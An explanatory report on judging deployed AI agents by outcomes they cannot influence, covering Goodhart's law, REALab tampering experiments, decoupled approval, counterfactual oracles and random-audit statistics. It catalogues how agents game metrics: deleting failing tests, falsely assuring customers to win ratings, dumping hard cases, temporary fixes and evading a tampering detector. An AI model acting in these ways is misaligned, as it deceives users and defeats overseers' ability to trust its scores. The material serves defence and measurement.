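# Measuring deployed AI agents by outcomes they cannot influence: delayed measures and independent random audits

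## How an AI agent can influence the number it is judged by

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as answering customers, editing files, running code and issuing refunds. The companies and public bodies that use agents can't read every conversation or check every change, so they rely on numbers to judge how well the agents work. These include a support agent's resolution rate, the share of tests a coding agent passes and the number of meetings a sales agent books. Managers use these numbers to decide whether to keep an agent, which version to run and how to train the next one. However, the agent's own actions help produce the numbers.

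The *outcome* is what the people deploying the agent want to happen in the world, such as a customer's problem staying fixed. The *metric* is the recorded number that stands in for the outcome, such as the share of tickets marked "solved". The *measurement channel* is the people, software and records that turn a fact about the world into a number. For a support ticket, the channel might run from the customer, who may or may not write back, through the ticketing software, which changes the ticket's status after some hours, to the dashboard that adds up the statuses.

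*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit the rewards they train on, defines the proxy gap as r\* − r̃, where r\* is the true objective and r̃ is the score that stands in for it. The survey attributes the gap to compression, meaning that many different courses of events get the same score. A customer whose router works again and a customer who has given up are both silent, so a metric based on silence treats them alike. The gap may do little harm for a while. Wang and colleagues write that a high score goes with real quality early in training, but that the two diverge as strong optimisation pushes the model towards unusual outputs that the scorer handles badly.

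Economists met the same problem long before. Goodhart's law says that a number tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the remark in a 1975 paper on the approach to monetary policy that the UK had adopted in 1971. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper, and it was reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). In the original wording, which Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) still use in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The better-known version is shorter, and comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on Keith Hoskin. She wrote "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on audit in British universities.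 The law is a tendency and has exceptions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) points to formal work in which it holds or fails depending on how prone the goal and the error in measuring it are to extreme values.

A metric can overstate an agent's performance even when the agent does not misbehave. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, the simplest of which is statistical. Let the metric M equal the goal G plus random noise. Picking the cases with the highest M then favours both high G and lucky noise. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a case whose M is ten points above average has an expected G only five points above average. So a company that tries twenty versions of a support agent and keeps the one with the best dashboard score should expect it to perform worse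 than that score, even if none of the twenty manipulates the dashboard.

A metric M can also stop tracking the goal G when it is pushed to extreme values where their old relation no longer holds, when an intervention breaks the causal link between them, or when another party with different goals manipulates the metric directly. An AI agent can trigger all of these mechanisms, because training and selection have shaped it to raise M, and the part of M that does not reflect G is often easier to raise.

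### Gaming and tampering

*Metric gaming* is raising the metric without a matching gain in the outcome, with or without anything like intent. *Tampering* is gaming that alters the measurement channel itself: the records, the scorer or the rater's beliefs. A teacher who changes exam grades, an example Manheim and Garrabrant use, is tampering. A pupil who memorises last year's exam answers is gaming the exam without tampering with it.

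*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses these terms differently. It reserves "tampering" for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and expressly excludes the "gaming" of a reward function. For agents at work, it is more convenient to use "gaming" in the wider sense that includes tampering, because in both cases the person reading the dashboard sees a number that went up while the outcome did not. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because a better-designed metric is a reasonable response to an agent that exploits flaws in the metric, but not to one that can change the recorded score.

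In a toy example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area times one weight, plus the number of rocks there times another. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so they intend the weights to be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. But the weights sit on tiles inside the grid, and the agent can switch a weight between these two values when it stands on that weight's tile. It earns the most reward by setting both weights to +1 and then pushing all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area. Choosing the right weights does not help the designers as long as the agent can reach the tiles.

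Real feedback channels have more parts than those in a gridworld, and an agent may be able to influence any of them. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes between rewriting the reward function's code, influencing the users whose feedback trains the function, and manipulating the function's inputs.

### Five routes to a better number

The most direct way for an agent to influence its score is to alter the record or the scorer. A coding agent whose task is to make a set of tests pass can delete the test that fails. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites earlier work that caught agents disabling the checks inside tests and falsifying intermediate metrics. The same paper adds that when agents rewrite their own supporting code, an altered scorer can carry over into the next version, so that the damage accumulates.

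An agent can also influence the person who fills in the record, without altering the record itself. For example, a support agent might warmly tell a customer that a refund is on its way when it isn't, then ask for a rating. If the customer sincerely gives five stars, the record accurately reflects their opinion, but that opinion is based on a false claim. Researchers have named some of the common milder forms, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis that social media recommendation algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes".

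Many metrics are rates, which an agent can also raise by changing which cases are counted. For example, if a resolution rate excludes conversations handed to a human, an agent can raise it by handing over every difficult one. The rate goes up even though the agent resolves no additional problems, and every record can still be accurate.

An agent can also influence its score through timing, because the result only has to look right when it is measured. For example, an agent responsible for a slow server can restart it without fixing the underlying fault. The server is fast when the monitoring software checks it an hour later, but it is slow again by the next morning.

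Finally, an agent can do the part of the job that the metric covers and neglect the rest. A coding agent scored on passing tests may write code that passes them all but that no colleague can maintain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, calls this "under-investment in unmeasured quality dimensions". It warns against combining such cases with manipulation of the test environment in a single rate of reward hacking, machine-learning researchers' usual term for what this report calls metric gaming. That seems right, if only because the two problems need different fixes.

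None of these routes requires intent, but some arise without it more easily than others. An agent neglects whatever goes unmeasured almost by default. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that reward hacking often reflects an agent optimising the objective exactly as its designers specified it. An agent can also come to influence raters, choose its cases or exploit timing without anyone planning it, through selection. If a company tries many sets of instructions for its agent and keeps whichever scores best, those it keeps will tend to include some that happen to discourage complaints, pass on hard cases or favour quick patches.

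Altering the record or the scorer looks the most deliberate because it takes steps aimed at the channel itself, but an agent may delete a failing test simply because deleting things made error messages go away in training. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether tampering requires advanced causal reasoning. The motive matters little for measuring the outcome, since the number is equally wrong either way. It matters more for predicting what the agent will do once someone has closed the loophole.

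### An invented example: the support agent

The following case and its figures are invented. A company's support agent handles 10,000 conversations a month. The dashboard counts a conversation as resolved if the customer does not reply within a day, and 8,000 conversations meet that test. The problem stays fixed in only 6,500 conversations, all of them among the 8,000.

The metric is therefore 80% and the outcome 65%. Of the month's 10,000 conversations, the dashboard correctly counts 6,500 as resolved and wrongly counts another 1,500 in which the problem persists or comes back. It does not count the remaining 2,000, which the agent did not fix. This example is simplified in that the dashboard never counts a resolved problem as unresolved. In a real support desk, some customers write back within the day just to say thank you, and a crude dashboard would count their problems as unresolved.

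The success rate also depends on the denominator. A lasting fix is reached in 65% of all conversations, but in 81.25% (6,500 out of 8,000) of those the dashboard counts as resolved. Both figures are correct, but a company that quotes the higher one as the rate for all conversations will think its agent performs much better than it does.

The dashboard does not show what happened with the 1,500 customers. Some may have believed a false assurance, some may have restarted a device and seen the fault return two days later, and some may have lost patience and phoned. Some of the 1,500 cases may involve no gaming, only ordinary mistakes that a test based on one day of silence does not catch. Gaming means a rise in the dashboard number without a matching rise in lasting fixes. If a new version of the agent raised the dashboard number to 8,500 while lasting fixes stayed at 6,500, the additional 500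 would be gaming, whatever had caused them.

### Two defences

The company could use a *delayed outcome measure*, which is taken some time after the agent has acted, when more of the consequences have shown. For example, it could ask after a month whether the fault has come back. The time between the action and the measurement is called the *lag*. Or the company could run a *held-out audit*, which checks the outcome on randomly chosen cases through a channel that the agent cannot affect. The company does not use the results to train the agent. Here, it might draw conversations at random from the full 10,000 and have staff test whether each customer's service works, without consulting the agent's notes.

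A small model from Hennessy and Goodhart suggests why delayed measures or independent random audits might help. In the model, a formula scores people on several inputs, and they can inflate an input at a cost. If one unit of an input adds β to the score, and inflating it by an amount a costs ca²/2, the best choice is a = β/c, and the score comes out too high by β²/c. The error grows with the input's weight, β, and shrinks as c rises. The model describes humans or firms that weigh costs against gains, which an AI agent may not do, but the formula still shows that a defence has to make c large for whatever the company measures. In the limiting case, the agent cannot influence the input at all, so c is infinite and the error is zero.

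Neither defence makes every route expensive.

| Route | Measuring later | Held-out audit |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the record or scorer | Closes it only if the agent cannot touch the later record either | Closes it if auditors collect their own evidence |
| Influencing the rater | Helps where events expose the false belief | Closes it if auditors check the fact and not the customer's opinion |
| Choosing which cases count | No help by itself | Closes it if the draw covers every case, including those handed over |
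| Acting on the timing | Closes it if the lag outlasts the temporary effect | Helps only if auditors look late enough |
| Doing only the measured part | Helps where the neglect has later consequences | Closes it if auditors check the whole job |

The defences depend heavily on the conditions in the table. An auditor who rings the customer on the same afternoon will find the restarted device working and pass it. A follow-up after a month will show that the fix did not last, but if the follow-up covers only conversations that the dashboard counted as resolved, it will miss the other 2,000. On average, an audit sample drawn from all 10,000 conversations will show 65% lasting fixes, while one drawn from the 8,000 will show 81.25%, however careful the auditors are. A company can also combine the defences by drawing a random sample, waiting a month and then checking it through its own channel.

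The company may use audit results to measure the agent but not to train it, even though they are the best data it has. By Goodhart's law, training on them would make the auditors' verdict a target, and training would favour whatever satisfies the auditors, whether or not the fix lasts. If the company also wants to train on feedback, it needs a setup in which the agent's action cannot change the feedback used to judge that action.

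## Formal results on feedback that the judged action cannot corrupt

The formal work on *decoupling*, which means keeping an action from affecting its own feedback, comes from reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Textbook RL assumes that the reward reaches the program intact. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption, because a deployed agent can affect the people and machines that score it. The paper's main example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The assistant could raise its ratings by getting the user addicted to games, since that would make the user's wishes easier to predict and therefore to satisfy.

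### Taking one action and asking about another

Kumar and colleagues model the problem as a *corrupt-feedback Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states of the world, actions that lead from one state to the next, and rewards. The corrupt-feedback version adds a question and an answer that may be distorted. Each step runs as follows.

1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and sends a query k to whoever gives the feedback.
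2. The action moves the world to a new state, s′.
3. The true answer to the query is δ(s, k).
4. The agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the corruption function.

The corruption depends on s′, which the agent's action helped produce, so a bad action can corrupt the feedback about itself. This is always a risk in standard RL, because the agent only gets feedback on the action it has just taken.

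The model also separates training from evaluation, whereas standard RL uses the same reward for both. The agent is trained on feedback that is open to influence, and the true reward, which the agent never sees and cannot influence, is used only to evaluate it. A company makes the same separation when it keeps audit results out of training, although it has to pay its auditors, while researchers get the true reward from a simulator for free.

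Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, use this model to build agents that learn from a supervisor's *approval*. The supervisor scores how good an action is, including all its later consequences, so the agent can be myopic, picking the action with the highest expected approval at each step without planning ahead. The agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action. At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from this policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and only that score changes the policy.

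A supervisor could get much the same protection by scoring every proposed action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would have to wait for each score. With decoupled approval, the supervisor can answer later.

The proof assumes that corruption is *additive* and *query-independent*. The agent receives δ(s, k) + c(s′), so tampering shifts the score by the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. In an example from the paper's appendix, the supervisor's approval is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, but the second leads to a state that adds 10 to any score. A standard agent receives 1 for the first action and 10 for the second, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent takes each action half the time, the offset averages 5 whichever action it asks about, so it receives average scores of 6 and 5. The first action's average score stays 1 point higher however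 often the agent tampers.

The general derivation takes a few lines. After each answer, a policy-gradient method (a common kind of RL algorithm) changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the score received times ∇ log π(k | s), the direction that makes action k more likely in state s. The average change is therefore proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)]
= E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

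The last term splits into a product because s′ depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of k. The factor E[∇ log π(k | s)] is zero because the probabilities of all the actions sum to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely by the same total. The corruption therefore drops out, and the average change equals what uncorrupted feedback would have produced. If the agent instead asks about the action it takes, the term no longer splits, and the action that caused the offset is credited with it.

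This works even if the supervisor does not recognise tampering. However, the offset cancels only on average. It still adds noise to individual updates, so an agent that tampers often will need more feedback to learn the same thing.

### The REALab test

REALab is a simulated 3D world in which the agent can reach its own feedback. The feedback is stored in a "register", a pair of blocks whose distance along one axis encodes a number. An agent that pushes or carries a block changes its own feedback. In the main task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the value read from the register ever differed from the value written to it by more than 10.

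| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard RL with feedback it could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than the agent whose feedback was out of reach. The latter had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate suggests how often an agent disturbs them by accident.

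The fall from 78% to 6% overstates what decoupling achieved, because the standard agent, unlike the decoupled one, also planned ahead and learned from rewards. With policy gradients, myopic approval alone cut tampering to 18%, and adding decoupling cut it to 6%. An agent with myopic approval tampered when it had the chance but did not seek chances out. It gathered apples as intended until its route took it past a register, and then threw the block. On a second task, decoupling did not reduce tampering. The rate with policy gradients was 1% with or without decoupling, and the rate with Q-learning was 3% with decoupling and 1% without. For that task, the researchers had trained the simulated supervisor to disapprove of tampering, which may have left little tampering for decoupling to prevent.

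Uesato and colleagues also trained an agent with a penalty for any tampering that a detector caught, but the agent learned to evade the detector.

These results are from 2020, on small agents, and are averaged over two training runs. The standard agents' tampering rate varied by 20% between runs. The supervisor was a neural network that could already do the task. A human would find supervising harder, because the decoupled agent asks about actions it does not take, and the supervisor has to imagine their results. Kumar and colleagues also expect more accidental tampering when the task and the feedback involve the same things. They note that a human supervisor is safer with an agent that handles inanimate objects than with one that has to talk to the supervisor. This makes a support agent that chats with the customers who rate it a hard case.

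Later work still uses myopic approval. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. The agent gains nothing from opaque multi-step plans, because the overseer won't approve of steps whose purpose is unclear. *MONA* describes the remaining problem, reward hacking within a single step, as easier to address. Tampering within a single step also remained under myopic approval in REALab, where decoupling reduced it.

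### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

In this literature, an *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. But its answers can still change the world, since a forecast that a share price will rise may make it rise. An oracle scored on accuracy can therefore do well by giving self-fulfilling answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle* to remove this incentive. Each time someone asks a question, a random draw has a small probability of triggering an *erasure*, which means nobody will ever read the answer. An automated system then records the hidden answer and scores the oracle after the event. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

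The oracle's reward is I · S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value of the quantity it was asked about, and o is its answer. S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². Since the oracle is scored only after an erasure, its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer, and an unread answer cannot change F.

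This design is a random audit because chance picks the cases, a separate channel measures them, and the oracle's answer cannot affect the fact being measured. It is also a delayed measure, because the scorer waits for the event. Unlike the results of a held-out audit, the scores are used to train the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke state that this is acceptable only as long as the oracle cannot manipulate the automated scorer.

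They tried the idea on 26 fictional companies with a small neural network. If nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed profit. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 on its own therefore earns 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. An oracle scored on public forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5, because the company would then earn exactly 10.5 (70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5). The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6. Its error fell to zero on the erased questions but not on the public ones.

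One drawback of the design is that people read forecasts of what would happen if nobody read them. Another is that the oracle learns only from erased answers, which nobody can use. If 1% of answers are erased, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. People also cannot get around an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world shaped by the second one's answer.

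Someone must also find out the truth without using the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if someone tests the treatment after the answer is erased. Finding out the truth can be expensive. Kumar and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a trading firm and subtly alters the function that computes its profit. The firm could expose the error by regularly selling everything it owns, but that would be very costly.

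*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that erases answers only inside the system's planning model. No real answers are discarded, but the system never observes what happens when nobody reads an answer. It has to calculate this from the model, so errors in the model lead to wrong answers.

The method suits forecasts better than actions, because a company can hide a prediction that a customer will call again and check it later, but cannot hide a refund or a router restart and still observe its effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a partial solution for advice that people have to act on, such as which research project to fund. To limit manipulation, the oracle may only choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. The funder backs the project the oracle recommends and another drawn at random from the list, and rewards the oracle for the difference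 between their results.

### Tracing incentives on a diagram

A designer can use a *causal influence diagram* to check, before training, whether an agent stands to gain from influencing its measure. The diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with some nodes representing the agent's decision and what it is trying to maximise. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) credits Everitt and others with rules for identifying two kinds of incentive from such a graph. An agent has a response incentive if it does better by reacting to some fact, and an instrumental control incentive if it does better by changing that fact as a means to its reward.

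A support agent's message can affect its reward through two chains of arrows. In the first, the message affects whether the router works, which affects the customer's rating and therefore the reward. In the second, the message affects what the customer believes about the router, which affects the same rating. The company wants only the first chain. If a technician's test replaces the rating, the customer's beliefs no longer affect the reward, but whether the router works still does.

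According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Everitt and colleagues used these diagrams to show when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward process. They also showed that counterfactual evaluation removes this incentive, as does having the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function. In their 2019 paper's world of rocks and diamonds, an agent of the second kind gains nothing by switching the weight for rocks from −1 to +1, because it would still count the rocks at −1. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that Everitt and colleagues also give a remedy for tampering with the reward function's input, which is to define the objective on the agent's belief about the state of the world rather than on what it observes. An agent that knows a picture is taped over its camera lens would then gain no reward from the picture.

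A diagram describes the objective, though, and the learning algorithm can add an incentive that the diagram does not show. Uesato and colleagues found this in a simplified version of their own decoupled Q-learning, which mostly learned to tamper in the example with scores of 1 and 0, even though the query there has no causal effect on the corruption. When its policy happened to favour tampering, the agent both tampered more and asked about tampering more, so it tended to ask about tampering when scores were inflated. They corrected this by giving more weight to the answers to rarely asked questions. With the correction, 98 of 100 runs favoured the right action more than 80% of the time, compared with 15 without it and none without decoupling. A company could make the same mistake by pooling feedback from several versions of its agent, if the version that inflates ratings also uses some action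 more than the others do.

### Whatever goes unmeasured

A measure that the agent cannot corrupt may still cover only part of the job. Economists have studied this problem since Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 multitask model. In that model, an employer pays for several tasks but can measure only some of them well, and the worker shifts effort towards those that are easy to measure. The preprint *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI agents and argues that some distortion is inevitable.

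In their model, quality has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers K < N of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. The people deploying it value dimension i at wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards a measured dimension at rᵢ. The agent behaves as if it valued a measured dimension at λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an unmeasured one at (1 − λ)wᵢ, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives its behaviour, as opposed to goals it has adopted from its designers. The agent always gives unmeasured dimensions the least weight relative to their true value, so it puts too little effort into them.

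How much the company loses depends on λ. In an example with two equally valuable dimensions, only one is measured, w and r equal 1, λ is one half, and quality is the square root of effort. An even split of effort would be best, but the agent puts 80% into the measured dimension, which lowers total quality by only about 5%. With λ close to 1, the agent neglects the unmeasured dimension almost entirely and the loss approaches 29%.

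Wang and Huang then argue that tools make the problem worse. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so do many pairs of tools, because the agent can combine them badly. If every pair adds a dimension, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools give at least 210. An evaluation budget that grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of these dimensions.

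The axioms are meant to be undeniable, but the proof also assumes that the evaluation measures some dimensions and ignores the rest. The stated axiom allows a single score that combines all of them. Wang and Huang reply that one number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator behind it. But in their model the company's objective is also one number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. If the score tracked that sum accurately, the agent would divide its effort exactly as the company wants. So a single measure close to the outcome, such as whether the fault came back within a month, may distort the agent's effort less than a long checklist of things that are easy to count.

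The proof also does not show that distortion keeps growing with the number of tools. That claim assumes that distortion rises steadily with the unmeasured share, which the earlier result does not establish. If nothing is measured, the model's own weights are all (1 − λ)wᵢ, which are in the right proportions, so there is no distortion. Wang and Huang acknowledge that neglect is milder where effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They only conjecture that agents above some level of capability will start to degrade the evaluation itself.

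Holmström and Milgrom's older, more modest point still holds. An audit that always checks the same three things gives an agent an incentive to focus on those things, even if nobody can tamper with the audit.

### What no method can guarantee

Every positive result above assumes something about how feedback goes wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that some such assumption is necessary. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that any corruption is possible. Then every world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption reverses the change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. It must therefore behave the same way in both, and whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. The paper measures loss by *regret*, the gap between an agent's true reward and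 that of the best agent that knows the true rewards. Every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

One of the paper's examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. A robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead cannot tell whether the reward for cakes is the false one. Treating the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward does not solve the problem. The paper constructs cases with only a few corrupt states in which an agent that reasons this way still does almost as badly as possible.

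Decoupling alone does not avoid the impossibility result, because an agent cannot tell a world without corruption from one in which every source is corrupt in the same way. But with decoupled feedback, it is enough to add the fairly weak assumption that at most q of the states from which the agent observes rewards give false readings. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, in which case most of the readings will be right. When q = 1, readings from three states are enough. For example, a company that checks a repair by a line test, a call to the customer and a later fault log can trust the majority if at most one of them is wrong. But if all three rely on the agent's own notes, a single false note can corrupt them all. The limit q has to come from knowledge of how the channels work,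 because the agent cannot infer it from the readings alone.

Decoupled approval can fail when the corruption depends on the question. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandising* if it raises the feedback only for queries about that same action. A support agent might persuade its supervisor that goodwill credits are excellent policy, after which the supervisor scores every question about goodwill credits too high, and the offset no longer cancels. In the example with two actions, let the bad action add 10 only to questions about itself, and let p be the probability that the agent takes it. Questions about the good action then score 1 on average, and questions about the bad one score 10p. When p is below 0.1, training still favours the good action, but when p is above 0.1, training makes the bad one more likely. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee might hold if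 agents rarely choose such actions, but they have not proved it. They also acknowledge that REALab does not satisfy the assumption of additive, query-independent corruption, so their theorem does not fully explain the low tampering rate observed there.

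## The statistics and incentives of random audits

A held-out audit relies on a random draw and a measurement channel the agent cannot reach, so it does not require a theory of how the agent corrupts its feedback. Statisticians call this *design-based* inference because its validity comes from how the sample was drawn, not from a model of the data. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as the traditional approach in official statistics, valid by construction because statisticians know the sampling design. Model-based estimates are often more accurate, but a wrong model can make them invalid.

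### Drawing and collecting the sample

A random audit draws its sample from a list of all cases, which in the running example are the month's 10,000 conversations. The list should come from a system the agent cannot write to, such as the gateway that connects calls and chats, because an agent that can keep failures off the list can keep them out of the audit. If the agent can close one conversation and open another about the same fault, a list of customers or faults is safer than a list of conversations, because the agent could otherwise multiply its easy cases.

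The company draws the sample after the agent has finished its work. If it drew the sample earlier, anyone who learned which cases were in it could treat those cases better. It also helps to save a copy of the dashboard's verdicts before the draw, so nobody can later correct them for the audited cases alone.

A separate collector then establishes the outcome, for example by testing the customer's line. The collector does not see the agent's notes and preferably does not know the dashboard result or the agent's version. The agent must not be able to detect whether a case is in the sample while it can still affect that case. If a follow-up call appeared in the case file, it would reveal that the case had been sampled, and the agent could reopen the case and fix it. Staged test customers carry a similar risk because some models recognise tests.

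A second language model can read transcripts much more cheaply than staff can, but it reads what the agent wrote, so it may not be a separate channel. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three such judges on the work of web-browsing agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not always help, because it strengthens whatever tendency the judge has on each case. Ameur and colleagues recommend random human audits as the default wherever there is a budget for them.

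### How many audits are enough

If a share p of all cases has a good outcome and auditors check n cases at random, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.65 and n = 400, the margin is 4.7 percentage points, so about 95% of such audits would give a figure between 60.3% and 69.7%. The dashboard's 80% is more than six standard errors above the true rate, so an audit of this size would almost certainly show that the dashboard's figure is too high.

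The total number of conversations hardly affects the margin of error. Auditing 400 gives the same margin of 4.7 points for a million conversations, and a slightly smaller one, 4.6, for 10,000, because the sample is then 4% of the total. Halving the margin requires auditing four times as many conversations.

Random audits can miss a rare harm entirely. If a harm occurs in a share q of conversations, n random audits include at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a harm in 0.5% of conversations, 400 audits have about an 87% chance of including at least one case.

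| Audits | Margin at a true rate of 65% | Chance of including a 0.5% harm | Chance of including a 0.1% harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.3 points | 39% | 10% |
| 400 | 4.7 points | 87% | 33% |
| 1,600 | 2.3 points | over 99.9% | 80% |

To have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a harm that occurs at rate q, a company needs roughly 3/q audits, or 600 if the rate is 0.5%. If 400 audits find no harm, the company can only conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.75%. These figures assume that auditors recognise the harm whenever they see it. If they recognise it half the time, the chance that 400 audits detect a harm with a 0.5% rate falls from 87% to 63%.

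The formulas also assume that cases are independent, which is false if one network outage causes 50 of the complaints. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 programming tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. Treating all the tasks as independent produced a false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations, and treating each repository as one unit reduced this to 3.5%.

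### Combining the audit with the dashboard

The dashboard in the example is wrong about the overall rate, but it gives the right verdict on 85% of conversations, and it covers all of them. The *difference estimator* uses both sources:

estimate = average metric over all cases + average of (outcome − metric) over the audited cases.

Suppose the auditors draw 400 conversations. The dashboard counts 316 of these as resolved, but the auditors find that only 254 of the problems stayed fixed. From the audit alone, the estimated share of problems that stayed fixed is 63.5%. The dashboard was wrong in 62 of the 400 cases, or 15.5%, each time by counting an unsolved problem as solved. Subtracting 15.5 points from the dashboard's overall 80% gives 64.5%. This estimate is higher because it corrects for the sample having slightly too few "resolved" conversations, 79% instead of 80%.

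The margin now depends on the variance of the dashboard's errors rather than that of the outcomes. Over all 10,000 conversations, the error is −1 in 15% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, compared with 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 for the outcomes. The margin therefore falls from 4.7 to 3.5 points. Reaching that margin with the audit alone would take about 710 cases.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions, and extends it from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the prediction-powered formula for an average is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this earlier work.

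The estimate stays unbiased even if the agent games the dashboard. Because the sample is random, the average error among audited cases equals, in expectation, the average error among all cases. If the agent inflates the dashboard by ten points, the correction also grows by ten points, and the auditors do not need to detect how the agent did it. Gaming can still reduce precision, as the following variants of the example show.

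| What the dashboard records | Dashboard rate | Combined estimate, on average | Margin with 400 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running example | 80% | 65% | 3.5 points |
| Every conversation as resolved | 100% | 65% | 4.7 points |
| A random 80% as resolved | 80% | 65% | 6.1 points |

If an agent marks everything as resolved, the dashboard adds no information, and the combined estimate is only as precise as the audit alone. If the dashboard's verdicts are random, the combined estimate is less precise than the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the verdicts according to how well they predict the audited outcomes. With random verdicts, the weight falls to about zero and the margin returns to 4.7 points. In the running example, the best weight is about 0.81, which reduces the margin only from 3.5 to 3.4 points.

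A related method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) also relies on random audits for its validity and uses judge models only to reduce the number of labels needed. Its intervals remained valid in tests with judges whose scores were all too high, and with judges that all failed on the same 8% of cases.

### When the correction fails

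The correction works only if the audited cases are a fair sample of the dashboard's errors and the auditors find the truth. It fails if the agent knows which cases auditors will check and behaves better on those. It also fails if someone cleans up the dashboard entries for audited cases before the errors are computed, because those errors will then look smaller than the errors in unaudited cases. If the auditors believe the same false assurance as the customer, the estimate will include their mistake, and a larger sample will only make the company more confident in it.

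A less obvious failure occurs when a company compares two versions of its agent but computes a single correction from all the audits together. Suppose the old version has a dashboard rate of 80% and the new one 85%, while both truly fix 65%. The dashboard is 15 points too high for the old version and 20 for the new one. With equal numbers of audits, the pooled correction is 17.5 points, so the estimates are 62.5% and 67.5%. The new version seems five points better, although it only games the dashboard more. Mozer shows that this bias equals the difference between the two versions' average errors and that more audits do not reduce it, so each version needs its own correction, computed from its own audits.

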